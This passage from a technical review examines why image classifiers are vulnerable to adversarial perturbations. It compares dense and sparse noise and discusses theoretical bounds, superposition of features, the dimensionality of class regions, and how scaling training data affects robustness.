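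The next table gives the bounds for 8-bit colour images, with c chosen so that the perturbation can change the answer on more than 99 percent of the class. The ℓ2 values use a second theorem from the same paper, which gives a tighter bound for images with many brightness levels. The ℓ∞ row is inferred from the formula by taking the limit as p grows.

| Measure | Growth with n in the main theorem | 32 by 32 | 224 by 224 | Common CIFAR-10 budget |
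|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, in entries | n | 92 | 633 | 60 (20 pixels) |
| ℓ2 | √n | 3.7 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | none | 1 | 1 | 8/255 |

An image has n² pixels, so an ℓ0 bound that grows as n covers a smaller share of them in larger images. The bound is 54 of 1,024 pixels at the smaller size and about 366 of 50,176 at the larger. The ℓ2 bound also shrinks relative to the distance between two random images, which grows as n. The ℓ∞ bound is the full pixel range at every size, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that dense noise of 8/255 will fool a classifier.

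These perturbations can look large to a person. Dai and Gifford compare them to line drawings, and show that the outline of a parachute changes few pixels but adds an obvious object to a photograph. Their theorem also applies to people. If a person labelling images on a screen gives no label to at least half of all possible images, because they look like static, then most of the images that do get a label are a small change away from having none.

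The theorem doesn't predict mistakes, because the correct answer may change along with the classifier's. It also gives all possible images equal weight, and almost all of them look like static. Photographs are such a tiny share of the total that they could all belong to the 1 percent that withstand the change. In practice, photographs are more fragile than the bound requires. The σ-zero attack typically had to change at most a few dozen entries, even on ImageNet, and the theorem can't explain why so few were enough.

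### Features that share dimensions

Two recent papers look for the cause inside the network. A layer with 20 units produces 20 numbers, so it has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which works well when only a few features are active at a time. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, because activating one feature also changes the readings of others. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that attackers could exploit this interference.

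Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was active, and attacked the networks with ℓ2 noise of 10 percent of the average input's norm. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, although it dipped when features were stored in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered both vulnerability and superposition, and roughly halved the average interference in a pair of networks they compared.

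Researchers cannot directly measure superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few active features at a time. They compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' outputs more accurately, which suggests less superposition. However, adversarial training might also make these outputs simpler in some other way.

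In the last group of layers, a PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. The paper calls this count "L0", which here refers to features inside the network, not changed pixels.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could recalculate the correct answer after any change. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The most effective ℓ2 perturbation is

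δ ∝ Wᵀ(v_t − v_s)

where W is the matrix that maps inputs to the narrow layer, and v_s and v_t are the directions of the correct class and the target class in that layer. The attack therefore also changes evidence for unrelated classes whose directions happen to overlap with this difference.

PGD's perturbations closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. That is weak evidence by itself, because PGD follows the gradient and the network is linear. In a more informative control experiment, the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, and 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples. Whether attacks transferred between networks also depended on how the networks arranged the classes. When correlations in the training data led all networks to nearly the same arrangement, 98 percent of attacks transferred,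 compared with 5 percent for uncorrelated data.

The researchers then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the class scores, and attacked them with ℓ∞ noise of 2/255. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how each attack would affect the scores of classes other than the correct one and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Using two dimensions instead of ten also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3 percent to 58.7 percent.

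Transformers without a narrow layer showed a similar pattern. Stronger weight decay, a form of regularisation, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The overlap between classes therefore explains little about the attack at 29 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them. Their measurements cover only the final class scores, so overlap in earlier layers could matter too.

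Neither paper limits the number of changed inputs, but we can work out what a sparse attack could do in the synthetic task. Suppose five classes share two dimensions, with their directions spaced evenly around a circle. The evidence for them is 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the first class is correct. Raising the third number by 0.13 makes the network choose the second class, because the third class's direction is next to the second's and far from the first's. Changing four of the numbers by 0.04 each has the same effect, and the first class is still correct in both cases.

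Superposition can therefore produce both kinds of failure. A few strong overlaps would make sparse noise more effective, while many weak ones would make dense noise more effective. The implications for photographs are less clear, because each pixel affects many features and the network transforms them through many layers.

### Class regions with too many dimensions

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to that class. They argue that this set has far more dimensions than the set of natural images of the class, and therefore fills so much of image space that almost any picture is close to it.

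To sample the set, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9. They then measured how many independent directions the samples varied in. One measure, the participation ratio, has the same form as effective support:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

where each λ is the variance along one of D perpendicular directions. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours and gives a lower bound.

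| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |

For CLIP, with full-size images, the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528. It was about as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

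In a toy model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set is at least (D − d)/6, so each extra dimension of the set lowers this bound by 1/6. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those whose sets had more dimensions had lower robust accuracy against ℓ∞ noise of 8/255, and a smaller squared ℓ2 change was enough to move a random image into the set. Some samples from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks looked like horses, dogs or deer.

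The sampling method partly links these measurements. If a short step from random noise reaches the set, the samples remain mostly random noise and so vary in almost every direction. A network whose classes are easy to reach will therefore appear to have high-dimensional classes, whichever property causes the other. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it counts every array that a network accepts but only natural photographs for people, who would also recognise many noisy or altered versions.

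Salvatore and colleagues didn't test sparse noise, and squared ℓ2 distance can't distinguish the two kinds of noise, since faint noise across the whole image and a single white dot can have the same ℓ2 norm. The five classifiers trained on dense noise did little better than an ordinary network when 20 pixels could change. If dimension determined vulnerability in general, robust networks should have done much better. The robust networks in Salvatore and colleagues' study come from the same RobustBench collection as those five, so they probably have a similar weakness. Measuring sparse robustness on all 18 networks would settle whether they do.

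### More training data and changes without a norm limit

All these tests limit the size of the noise. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers without such a limit. Their training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The six types of attack, none of which used the classifiers' gradients, were random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, changes involving everyday objects, common image corruptions, and artistic renderings.

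Attacks succeeded on average 3.2 percentage points less often against models trained on ten times as much data. Across the study's full range of dataset sizes, that trend would lower the success rate from about 36 to 23 percent. The rate was 13.4 points lower for models ten times as large. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so the simple trend for data mixes the two effects. Data quality seemed to matter too, since attacks on the best model, DINOv2-G, succeeded only 10.3 percent of the time, and it slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many images.

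The researchers also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images covered with semi-transparent geometric masks. This improved the networks' accuracy on images with masks of new shapes, but not of new colours. Six people who labelled 25 images at each level of opacity stayed above 93 percent accuracy. Larger datasets evidently don't remove these failures quickly. This fits the fragile-features account, because a larger sample of the same kind of images would contain the same fragile patterns, but it also fits the geometric accounts.

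### Which theories the contrast can separate

Comparing dense and sparse noise counts most clearly against theories that give each classifier a single level of vulnerability. Training on dense noise can greatly improve robustness to dense noise while barely changing robustness to sparse noise, so neither the dimension of a class region nor its ℓ2 distance from an image is enough to explain both. A theory also has to specify which directions lead out of the class and how many pixels they involve. Dai and Gifford's theorem distinguishes between norms, but it is uninformative about small ℓ∞ noise and allows sparse noise to change far more pixels than real attacks need to.

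Comparing the two kinds of noise can't yet distinguish between the theories of fragile features, tilted boundaries and superposition, because each allows a classifier to be vulnerable to both kinds. The theories may also be compatible. A faint texture could at the same time be a fragile feature of the dataset, the direction in which a boundary tilts, and a feature that shares dimensions with others inside the network.

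A sharper test would be to run sparse attacks on Stevinson and colleagues' narrow-layer transformers. If overlap between classes causes both dense and sparse failures, widening the layer should make both kinds of noise less effective, and the overlaps should predict how changing a few pixels affects the other classes' scores. If only the dense attacks fit these predictions, sparse failures would need a different explanation.
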